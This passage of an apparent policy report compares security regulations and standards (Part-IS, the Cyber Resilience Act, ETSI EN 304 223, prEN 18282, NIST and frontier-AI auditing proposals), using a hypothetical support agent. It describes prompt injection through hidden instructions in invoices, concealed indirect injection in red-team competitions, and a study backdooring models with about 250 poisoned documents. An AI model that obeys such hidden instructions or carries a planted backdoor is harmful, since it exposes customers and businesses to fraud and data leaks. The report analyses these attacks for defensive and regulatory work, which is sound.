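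A second set of EU rules, called **Part-IS**, covers organisations. It has applied to companies that design and build aircraft, and to airports, since October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic control since February 2026. Each organisation must run an information security management system much like the one in ISO/IEC 27001 and report serious incidents and weaknesses within 72 hours. An authority that finds serious failings can suspend the organisation's approval to operate.

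Part-IS requires an organisation to include everything that could affect aviation safety, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 lets the organisation choose the scope. An airline therefore could not leave out an important network the way SK Telecom and KT did. But Part-IS covers only risks to safety. In September 2025 an attack on Collins Aerospace, which supplies check-in software, caused long queues and cancelled flights at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. Part-IS did not yet apply, but even now an organisation might reasonably conclude that check-in software is out of scope because its failure would not endanger an aircraft.

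There is little evidence about the effect of these rules. No airliner is known to have crashed because of a cyberattack, but that was also true before the rules existed.

DO-326A dates from 2014 and has no specific process for trained models. EASA is dealing with AI separately, and in November 2025 it published its first detailed proposals for showing that an AI system in aviation is trustworthy.

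### Connected products: the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. It excludes cars, medical devices and certified aircraft equipment because they have their own EU rules. Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027.

It has two lists of requirements. The first covers the product, which must have "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". Where the maker's risk assessment shows they are relevant, the product must also meet 13 more specific requirements, such as secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. The second list covers the maker, which must keep a software bill of materials, test the product regularly, fix flaws without delay and tell users about them.

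Who checks the product depends on what it does:

| Category | Examples | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most products | The maker |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, routers, smart-home assistants | The maker, if it fully follows a harmonised standard or an accepted equivalent; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | An outside body |
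| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An EU certification scheme if the Commission requires one; otherwise an outside body |

The outside body can either examine the product's design and test samples of it, or approve the maker's quality system and then monitor it, which is closer to a management-system audit. Customers may learn little from either approach. For example, a body that examines the design may release its report only with the maker's agreement.

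The maker has to support the product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. Ireland's NCSC confirms in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* that the duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026. After the 24-hour early warning, the maker has to send fuller information within 72 hours of learning of the attacks and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, while the other requirements apply to older products only if somebody substantially modifies them.

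A company that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Authorities can also order a withdrawal or recall, even when a product complies with the act, if it still poses a serious risk, such as to people's safety. They must also carry out joint inspections, for which they may buy products under a false identity. These inspections resemble the surprise rechecks in the Gujarat pollution experiment and give makers that assess themselves a reason to be honest.

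It is too early to measure the effect. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications is due by September 2028, and the Commission's first review of the act by December 2030.

### Standards that arrive late

The Commission has asked the European standards bodies for 41 standards to support the act, with deadlines from August 2026 to October 2027. The last are due only six weeks before the act applies in full.

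A delay in the harmonised standards would affect some makers much more than others. The maker of an ordinary product can assess itself with or without a harmonised standard, but the maker of a browser can do so only if it follows one or an accepted equivalent, such as an EU certificate. If neither exists, it has to go to an outside body, and many companies might need one at the same time. The Commission can write its own technical specifications if the standards don't arrive.

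In the meantime, makers have the Commission's July 2026 guidance, which has more than 80 pages of explanation and examples. It is not binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects authorities and outside bodies to consult it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

### Would the act cover the support agent?

That depends on how the company delivers the agent. If shops use it only through a website, it is a cloud service, and the European Union leaves most such services to NIS2, its security law for organisations. If the company sells a plug-in that shops install, the plug-in is a product, and the servers the company runs to make it work are covered too.

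The act might still not cover the base model, because it excludes cloud services that somebody else designs and runs independently of the maker. If the base model's supplier hosts it, the support company would be responsible for the plug-in and its own servers, but the model, which is the part that follows hidden instructions, might not count as part of the product. The company would still have to include the risk in its own assessment.

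A strict reading of the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could keep the agent off the market because of prompt injection. The support company would probably argue that the flaw is not exploitable in practice because conventional code limits what the agent can access and spend. Regulators could accept this argument for the order lookup, but it would be weaker for false statements about a shop's returns policy, which no code can catch.

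The act contains little specifically about AI, but a high-risk AI system that meets the act's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity rule in the EU's AI law. The act also puts smart-home assistants, many of which now use language models, in class I.

### Who decides how much security is enough?

In every sector, companies have to assess the risks, keep evidence of how they addressed them and continue to deal with flaws after sale. The FDA and the EU both require a list of software components, but neither law requires a record of a model's training data.

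The largest difference is in how each sector decides how much security is enough:

| Sector | What sets the level | Who can disagree before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | The attacker to be resisted; the plant's owner chooses the level | The buyer |
| Medical devices | Harm to patients | The FDA |
| Aviation | Harm to the aircraft and the people in it | EASA or a national authority |
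| Connected products | The maker's own risk assessment | Usually nobody |
| Cars, under UN Regulation 155 | The maker's own risk assessment | The approval authority |

No sector relies on only one of these approaches. A water company chooses security level 3 for its chlorine equipment because of the harm an attack could do. The FDA has no fixed security levels for devices, as *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025) notes, but its reviewers expect more evidence when the risk is greater. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the type of product determines who checks it, but the maker judges what protection is "appropriate".

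A level based on harm does not specify which attackers to plan for, so two engineers can agree that a leak would be severe and still build very different defences. A level based on the attacker solves this, but someone must first decide which attackers matter. If the maker decides alone, it has the same incentive to be lenient as the support company had with its customers' addresses.

Those addresses also show a gap in the IEC 62443 levels. The attacker might be the violent partner of a woman who has moved house. His few resources and lack of special skills suggest level 2, but he has the high motivation of a level 4 attacker. He may reword his message to the agent every evening for a month. The support company would do better to describe him in its requirements than to pick a level, and to give its testers a month to try the same thing.

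## What do the standards written for AI require?

Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and connected products have had to fit trained models into rules designed for other technology, but standards bodies have started writing standards specifically for AI. ETSI finished its baseline, EN 304 223, in December 2025, and ISO and IEC published a guide to attacks on AI in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC are still drafting a standard to support the EU's AI Act, and NIST is adapting its existing security guidance piece by piece. The support company could follow ETSI's document today because it is the only one that is both finished and written as requirements.

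### How ETSI's baseline works

EN 304 223 began as the UK's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the country's technology ministry, DSIT, submitted to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025. National standards bodies then commented and voted on it, and had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the final text and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard covers systems intended for deployment, including generative AI, but not models that academics build only for research.

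The standard has 13 principles in five phases. Each principle contains several numbered provisions, and the verbs matter here as much as in any other standard:

| Phase | Subjects of the principles | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 18 of 26 |
| Development | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 of 31 |
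| Deployment | Information and support for users | 4 of 5 |
| Maintenance | Updates, monitoring | 3 of 8 |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 of 2 |

ETSI divides most of the duties among three roles. A *developer* creates or adapts a model or system. A *system operator* deploys or maintains one, including for customers. A *data custodian* controls who may use the data and protects its integrity. One company can have several roles. The support company is a developer because it fine-tunes the model, a system operator because it runs the agent for shops, and the data custodian of its training conversations. The base model's supplier is also a developer, and each shop is the data custodian of its own order records.

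Dividing the duties this way helps address a common supply-chain failure, in which each company assumes another has done the testing. Under ETSI's rules, the developer must test whatever it releases, and the system operator must test again before deployment, with the developer's help. A company that plans to use someone else's released model must also re-run evaluations on it, so the support company can't rely solely on its supplier's published test results.

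### The duties that would change daily work

The support company must keep an inventory of its AI assets and how they connect, and must track their versions. The assets would include the model weights, training conversations, prompts and tools. If the inventory links each version of the agent to its training data, an engineer who finds a poisoned conversation can look up which versions were trained on it.

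ETSI requires fine-tuning to take place in a separate environment, with technical controls that isolate it from the live system. Training data that isn't public may exist only in the training and development environments, so an engineer could not keep conversations from the training set on the live server for debugging. The deployed model's weights may still contain memorised pieces of those conversations. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers check whether somebody could reconstruct training data from the model's answers.

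ETSI requires developers who use data from public sources to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how they used it, because people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of each web page, and the date and time of collection. The date is useful because a page can change. If an attacker controlled a website for one week in March, an investigator can use the date to check whether the developer copied the site during that week.

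A developer that passes model components to others must release a **cryptographic hash** of each one, a short code computed from the file that changes if anybody alters the file. After downloading the base model, the support company can compute the hash and compare it with the supplier's. A match is strong evidence that nobody changed the file on the way, provided the company got the published hash from a source it trusts. It is no evidence that the model is free of backdoors, because a supplier that had unknowingly trained one in would still publish a correct hash. If the supplier hosts the model, the support company has no file to check.

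When the company retires a model, it must involve the data custodians and securely delete the applicable data and configuration details. This could destroy evidence needed for a later investigation, for example if somebody discovers in November that an attacker poisoned a version retired in June. ETSI recommends that developers document a retention time, so the company can decide in advance how long to keep old versions and training sets, and can tell the shops.

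Other duties are more familiar from ordinary security. The company must test its incident and recovery plans, publish a policy for reporting flaws, and limit attacks through any interface it offers to outsiders. ETSI gives the example of capping how fast anyone can send queries, which slows an attacker trying to copy the model or overwhelm its defences.

### Where "should" takes over

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement and 23 contain only recommendations. The recommendations are concentrated in the parts about how a system behaves. Seven of the ten provisions in Principles 9 and 12, which cover testing and monitoring, are recommendations.

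The support company must test its agent, for example, but using independent testers with the right skills is only recommended. It must log what the agent and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended, so it could meet the logging requirement without anyone reading them. Recommendations may be sensible for a baseline that has to fit a three-person firm as well as a bank, since independent testers are expensive. But a shop can't assume that a supplier following EN 304 223 has used independent testers.

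It is less clear whether the company must retest the agent after each weekly update. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but it does not define "major". An auditor might instead rely on the requirement that developers test all models and systems they release, which arguably covers every weekly version. The company could reply that ETSI would not have made retesting a recommendation if it were already compulsory. The shop can most simply avoid this argument by requiring retesting in the contract.

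Hall, the government official who described the standard's development in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, wrote that it would turn secure-by-design principles into "clear, testable requirements". Some of the requirements are clear and testable. For example, anybody can check whether a hash exists and matches. Others depend on judgement, such as the duty to put "proportionate protections" in place for confidential model weights, where one auditor might accept a password and a locked server room and another might not.

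ETSI plans a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess systems against the baseline. The technology trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that this document was still in development when the standard came out. It still appears to be unpublished, and ETSI's committee page, *TC SAI*, does not feature it. An audit firm can offer its own assessment in the meantime, but a shop comparing two reports would not know whether the assessors had applied the same tests.

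An ETSI guide, TR 104 128, helps companies implement the standard by working through particular cases. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists a company's chatbot for customers among them. When it announced the standard, ETSI (2026) promised a report applying the principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. The report's planned subjects include deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright.

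ETSI TS 104 008, published in January 2026, sets out a method for automated, ongoing assessment, because ETSI (2026) considers audits at a single point in time insufficient for systems that keep changing. The support company could use this method to run its hidden-instruction tests on every weekly version and send the results to an assessor. But someone has to set the limit that the software checks results against, and EN 304 223 doesn't specify a maximum rate at which an agent may obey hidden instructions.

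### What the AI Act demands

ETSI says its baseline is meant to support the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, although the baseline is not a harmonised standard. The relevant provision is Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The article contains no test methods or figures, so providers need a standard to judge what might be enough.

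An AI system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is part of a product that already needs an outside check under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. An agent that answers delivery questions and issues refunds would not normally be high-risk. It would probably become high-risk if a shop used it to judge which customers were creditworthy enough to pay by instalments, because the act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The support company should therefore specify in its contracts what shops may use the agent for.

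The obligations for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because standards were late.

### The draft standard behind Article 15

CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), better known as prEN 18282, is the draft that would give providers a method for Article 15(5). It is written for high-risk systems, though other providers can use it. Suppose the support company did sell a version of its agent that assesses customers for instalment plans. It would go through these steps:

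1. Determine the circumstances, including what the agent is for, where it runs and which assets matter.
2. Identify vulnerabilities specific to AI. One might be that the agent reads documents supplied by the applicant.
3. Identify threats, such as an applicant who hides an instruction to approve the plan in a bank statement.
4. Determine which risks are relevant and whether to accept them.
5. Select and implement measures.
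6. Test them against acceptance criteria.
7. Document all of this, including instructions for the shops that use the agent.

Under the draft, the results feed into the risk management system that the AI Act requires, which also covers problems such as unfair decisions. The draft does not create a separate system.

For each class of attack in Article 15(5), the draft has separate subclauses for the five kinds of measure. "Control" has a narrower meaning here than in ISO/IEC 27001, because it refers to limiting the consequences of an attack over time. For poisoned training conversations, the support company's measures might look like this:

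| Kind of measure | Example for the support company |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Train only on conversations linked to a genuine order |
| Detect | Compare the new version's decisions with the previous version's on the same test cases |
| Respond | Stop the release and keep the previous version running |
| Resolve | Remove the planted conversations and fine-tune again from a clean copy of the base model |
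| Control | Keep a spending limit in conventional code, whatever the model has learned |

This breakdown is useful because companies tend to spend their effort on prevention. A team that has to fill in all five rows will notice if it has a filter for suspicious conversations but no plan for when the filter misses one.

The draft is less detailed about language models. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its clause on threats to generative AI is only about a page long and lacks the five subclauses. The committee may have expected providers to treat a hidden instruction as a form of model evasion, whose clause has all five. A provider could reasonably be unsure which measures an assessor will look for.

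The testing clause covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, leaks of confidential information, and exploitation of the model or algorithm, as well as "red-team" exercises in which testers combine attacks. One subclause covers which events in a system's life should trigger tests, and another covers how much testers assume the attacker knows. Both fill gaps in ETSI's baseline. The experiments described below show that the attacker's assumed knowledge matters a great deal in practice.

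The draft's stated aims include "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. But the subclause on acceptance criteria is well under a page, so it probably doesn't set a separate pass mark for each kind of attack. Providers will probably have to set and justify many of these marks themselves.

### What the draft leaves out

The draft standard prEN 18282 covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. This avoids repeating ISO/IEC 27001, but attackers can exploit either kind of weakness. The draft defines a confidentiality attack as one that exploits a system's outputs, responses or interfaces. Reconstructing a model by sending it thousands of questions fits that definition, but breaking into the server and copying the weights file looks like conventional theft, although the loss may be greater. A provider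 could therefore follow every clause of the draft and still store its weights on a badly protected server.

An annex recommends that companies include AI in their information security management system, which would help close this gap. The annex is informative, so companies don't have to follow it.

Providers can also use alternative measures when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", but must justify this in the technical documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because researchers may find a better defence before the committee can revise the text, and a method that works for an image classifier may not exist for a language model. However, for most of the uses on the act's list, providers assess their own systems before sale, so an outsider may see the justification only if an authority asks for it later.

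Another problem is in the definitions, where one note describes cybersecurity risk in terms of harm "to an organization", wording based on the ISO/IEC 27000 series. The draft refers elsewhere to harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, but this note repeats the focus on organisations that the JRC criticised in international AI standards. If the note stays in the final version, a provider might use it to rank a leak of one customer's address as minor. The committee could prevent that by adding harm to individuals to the note.

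National bodies received the text for comment in May 2026. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated 15 May. The comment period normally lasts twelve weeks, after which the committee must review the replies and prepare a final version. That version will give a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal.

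In October 2026 the Commission announced that it had published the reference to another AI standard, EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A provider can therefore rely on a harmonised standard for quality management, but must itself show that its defences against poisoning and manipulated inputs are adequate.

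Some providers can instead meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, as long as the declaration of conformity shows that the product has the level of protection Article 15 requires. They must still address accuracy and robustness separately. Standards for this route are only starting to appear. The first came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

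### Guidance from ISO and NIST

ISO/IEC 27090 (ISO/IEC, 2026) covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page on each. It describes each attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. ISO and IEC began work on the standard in 2022, and the Serbian standards body's catalogue gives its publication date as 14 October 2026.

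ISO presents ISO/IEC 27090 as guidance, so it contains no requirements that a company could be certified against. It could still fill the gap that ISO/IEC 27001 leaves on machine learning. If the support company chooses to adopt a measure against poisoning from ISO/IEC 27090 and lists it in its Statement of Applicability, an auditor can check whether the measure is in place and record a failure if it isn't.

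A commentary on the standard, ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, criticises it for focusing on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely ignoring accidents and insiders. The easiest route to the support company's weights was through a dishonest engineer with a laptop, a threat that a team using only ISO/IEC 27090 as its checklist might miss. The commentary also notes that the standard covers the threats that concern a system's owner, so harm to users and third parties needs separate attention.

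NIST is instead extending documents that American companies and agencies already use. The most complete result is SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, which adds AI tasks to NIST's framework for secure software development. These tasks include protecting weights from unauthorised access and checking training data for poisoning before using it. SP 800-218A covers building and fine-tuning models and integrating them into other software, but not running the finished system. The support company could therefore use it for fine-tuning but would need something else for monitoring and incidents.

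The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. A preliminary draft from December 2025 covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Most other documents in this group do not cover the last of these. Under the profile, the support company would reconsider its rating for stolen weights when AI tools make break-ins easier.

NIST's third project adapts SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An *overlay* is a set of these controls chosen and adjusted for a particular situation. In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays for AI, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The single-agent overlay would suit the support company best. The overlays may eventually have more force than NIST's other guidance, because US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 controls to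 their systems and could demand the same from suppliers.

The documents compare as follows:

| Document | Requirement or guidance | Subject | Legal effect | How somebody can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Both; 49 of 72 provisions contain a requirement | AI models and systems through their whole life | No legal presumption; contracts can require it | Audit, but the companion on assessment appears unpublished |
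| prEN 18282 | Requirements, still in draft | AI-specific attacks on high-risk systems | None yet; a presumption under the AI Act if the Commission cites the final text | Tests and documents, usually assessed by the provider |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance | Threats to AI systems and ways to mitigate them | None | Indirectly, through an ISO/IEC 27001 audit |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Guidance | Development of generative and other large models | None by itself | Customer's review or the developer's own statement |
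| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Guidance, in draft | AI security, AI in defence and AI-assisted attacks | None | The organisation compares its practice with the profile |
| NIST control overlays | Adapted controls, in development | Several kinds of AI system | Potentially binding on US federal agencies | The control assessments that agencies already use |

ETSI has mapped its baseline to the NIST profile and to Singapore's AI security guidelines, which should let a company reuse some of its evidence.

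### A hidden instruction under ETSI's rules

Suppose again that an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice and the support agent reads it. ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which plainly includes the invoice. But no provision in the standard mentions prompt injection by name, and indirect prompt injection appears only in the introduction.

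| Requirement | What the company might do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give the system only the permissions it needs | Use conventional code to return only the current customer's orders and to cap refunds | The agent misuses access that it does need |
| Manage the risk of unnecessary functions | Turn off image reading if shops need only text | The attacker puts the instruction in text |
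| Check and clean data and inputs | Remove invisible text from invoices | The agent obeys an instruction in visible text |
| Make human oversight work where it serves as a safeguard | Show staff the original invoice beside the refund request | A busy employee approves without reading |
| Test before release | Send the agent invoices with hidden instructions | An attacker finds wording that nobody tried |
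| Log actions | Record every tool the agent uses and what it had just read | Nobody looks at the logs |
| Maintain a tested incident plan | Let night staff switch off refunds | The agent has already paid some out |

A company that did all this would be much safer than one that relied on telling the model to ignore suspicious invoices. The measure in the first row provides most of the protection, because it limits the damage even when the model obeys the attacker.

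One ETSI provision requires developers and system operators to make their systems able to withstand adversarial attacks. The sensible reading is that the system as a whole has to withstand an attack, even if the model inside it does not. Nobody can currently guarantee that a model will never follow a hidden instruction, so the support company could not comply with a stricter reading, and ETSI acknowledges in another provision that a higher level of risk will remain despite controls. An auditor could therefore accept an agent that sometimes follows instructions hidden in an invoice, provided the consequences stay within limits.

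Because of those limits, ETSI's baseline has the same problem as management-system standards, which let an organisation decide how much risk to accept. System operators must apply controls based on considerations that include cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". The support company therefore decides how often its agent may give customers false information about returns. The company has less freedom than under ISO/IEC 27001 because it cannot skip the permissions, tests or logs, but it has almost as much freedom to decide what results are acceptable.

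ETSI also requires developers to tell system operators about any threat they cannot resolve, and operators must then tell end-users. The support company therefore could not accept the risk of prompt injection without telling the shops. A shop that learned about the problem might decide to stop the agent from reading attachments, which the support company might never have proposed.

### How well do the defences hold?

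Everything in the table except the conventional code and the human checks depends partly on the model resisting manipulation. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recently published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The researchers designed attacks for each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and got through most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

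The difference arises mainly because developers had often used a fixed set of known attacks in the original tests, whereas a real attacker sees what fails and changes the next attempt. A test report is therefore weak evidence, however low the failure rate, if it omits whether the testers knew about the defence and could adapt to it. The draft prEN 18282 at least addresses what testers should assume about the attacker's knowledge, while EN 304 223 leaves that to the company.

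Complete agents have also failed when attacked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 tries.

A later competition tested attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as emails and documents. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack counted as a success only if it also hid what had happened from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant.

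The choice of base model therefore matters a lot, since one was 17 times more resistant than another. But even at a 0.5% success rate, somebody who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The real risk could be lower, because models released since the competition may do better and its participants were more skilled than most people who would send an invoice to a shop. It could also be higher, because attackers share what works. The requirement to conceal the attack matters for the support company's logs, because customers will not report a reply that looks normal, and only somebody who compares the reply with the agent's actions will notice the attack.

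A more promising approach changes the system around the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes one such design, called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts information from the untrusted document. Conventional software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against security rules before any tool acts. An instruction in an invoice cannot add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never read the invoice.

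On a standard set of agent tasks, the system completed 77% with these protections, compared with 84% for an undefended system. A shop might accept that loss for refunds but not for questions about opening hours. If an invoice contains a false amount, the second model will still extract it. The support agent also takes requests directly from strangers, so an attacker may write the request that shapes the plan. The company would therefore still need its refund cap and its check on whose orders the agent can see.

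No standard in this group requires such a design. A committee would have good reason to hesitate to require one, because a better design may appear next year. It could instead require that text from an untrusted source cannot by itself trigger an action above a stated level of harm. Developers could meet that rule in several ways, and testers could check it without guessing every possible wording of an attack.

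Evidence about data poisoning supports keeping better records. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted malicious documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). About 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor in every size they tried, although the larger models trained on far more clean data. The backdoor only made the model produce nonsense after a trigger phrase, and the researchers did not test the largest commercial models.

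If the pattern holds more widely, a company could be at risk even when an attacker controls only a tiny fraction of its data. If the support company trained on 200,000 conversations, an attacker's 250 would be about one in 800, and a person checking a random sample of 100 would have an 88% chance of seeing none of them. ETSI's source records would not stop the attack, but they could show that the 250 conversations came from a handful of new accounts and let engineers find every version of the agent trained on them.

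The company can use these results when it writes the notice that ETSI requires about unresolved threats. It could state that testers who knew the defences spent two weeks sending hostile invoices, that they never obtained another customer's order or exceeded the refund cap, and that they made the agent misstate the returns policy in 6 of 400 attempts. A shop could then decide whether to let the agent discuss returns. A notice that said only "Our agent may be vulnerable to prompt injection" would satisfy a lenient auditor but give the shop very little information for that decision.

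## Could such standards govern the most capable AI systems?

A shop that learns how often the support agent misstates the returns policy can stop it from discussing returns. But if a far more capable model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients had no say in whether the attacker could use it. This is the main reason for wanting a regulator to check such models, as regulators check cars. People in the field call them *frontier* models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for general-purpose systems at most a year behind the best.

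### The vehicle regime, applied to a model developer

UN Regulation 155 has four parts that a regulator could adapt:

| For cars | A possible version for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| An authority certifies the carmaker's security management | An authority certifies the developer's security management, wherever the developer trains, tests or stores models |
| The authority approves each vehicle type before sale | The authority approves each model before release, and perhaps earlier |
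| The carmaker reports at least once a year | The developer reports several times a year, and at once after a serious incident |
| The authority can withdraw the certificate and then the approvals | The authority can do the same, and the developer must stop offering the models concerned |

The regulator would not need to know how to build a frontier model, because the developer would identify the risks, choose the defences and supply the evidence. An official could refuse approval if the evidence was poor. Companies can leave their research computers out of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but the developer could not do so here. The developer would also have a reason to keep monitoring a model after release, because it could lose the right to sell the model.

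The timing would have to change, however, because a car is mainly dangerous once it is on the road, whereas a thief can steal a model that the developer never releases. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect developers to get more and more of a frontier model's value from using it for their own research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A regulator that followed this advice would have to start work months before the developer had a product to sell.

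Such a standard would also need a rule for updates. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each audit finding should come with the assumptions behind it and lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, if an auditor found a model acceptable on the assumption that it could not use the internet, the finding would lapse as soon as the developer gave the model a web browser, even if the certificate had not expired.

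### Who proposes what

Brundage and colleagues propose private audits of whole AI companies, including their internal use of AI, their information security and how their managers make safety decisions. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

The paper defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 roughly matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for frontier AI in general. Level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at level 3 or 4, and the paper calls for research to make them possible.

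The paper draws on food and product safety, aviation, penetration testing and financial auditing. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. It proposes accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors, which could revoke their accreditation. It relies mainly on insurers and government buyers to get companies to take part. A developer that failed an audit might therefore lose contracts or insurance, but it could still release the model.

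Several of the paper's many contributors work for groups that assess AI models, such as Apollo Research, Transluce and METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They know from experience how little access outsiders get, and the proposal could bring their employers work.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents. He borrowed the idea from banking, where some regulators place supervisors inside a bank, and said Anthropic would grant this access whatever its competitors did. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes and criticizes the proposal.

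OpenAI said the same month that it wanted mandatory national AI safety rules based on a model's capabilities. Until Congress acts, it supports state legislation, including two California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. It also wants to develop industry standards with other leading developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that governments should require developers, firms that host models and businesses that deploy them to secure the systems they control. That rule would apply to both the company selling the support agent and the supplier of its base model.

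### What developers already have to do

Parts of such a regime exist. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers it runs on. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025.

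A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter sets a *security goal*, which specifies the attackers it intends to resist. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects. The developer then chooses measures to meet the goal, guided by a list in an appendix, and keeps them in place until it securely deletes the weights or publishes them. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

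California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as TensorFeed, an AI news site, explains. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights and incorporate national and international standards and best practices agreed in the industry.

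The law does not require any particular standard. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with both the California law and the EU code in mind, and the framework cites ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the standards that informed its approach. That standard contains little on security, so the citation is weak evidence of how well the company protects its weights.

| Part of the vehicle regime | EU | California |
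|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the company | None; developers who sign the code give the EU's AI Office their safety framework | None; the developer publishes its framework |
| Approval before release | None; developers who sign the code submit a report on the model | None; the developer publishes a report |
| Reporting | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
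| Withdrawal | The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

Neither jurisdiction requires developers to get permission first. The California law also lets developers write the rules they must follow, as a management-system standard does, but developers can be fined for breaking them.

Congress has not yet passed a national law. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as a variation on the Frontier Act, another proposal, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would be better than no law, because it would override so much state law. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic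 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

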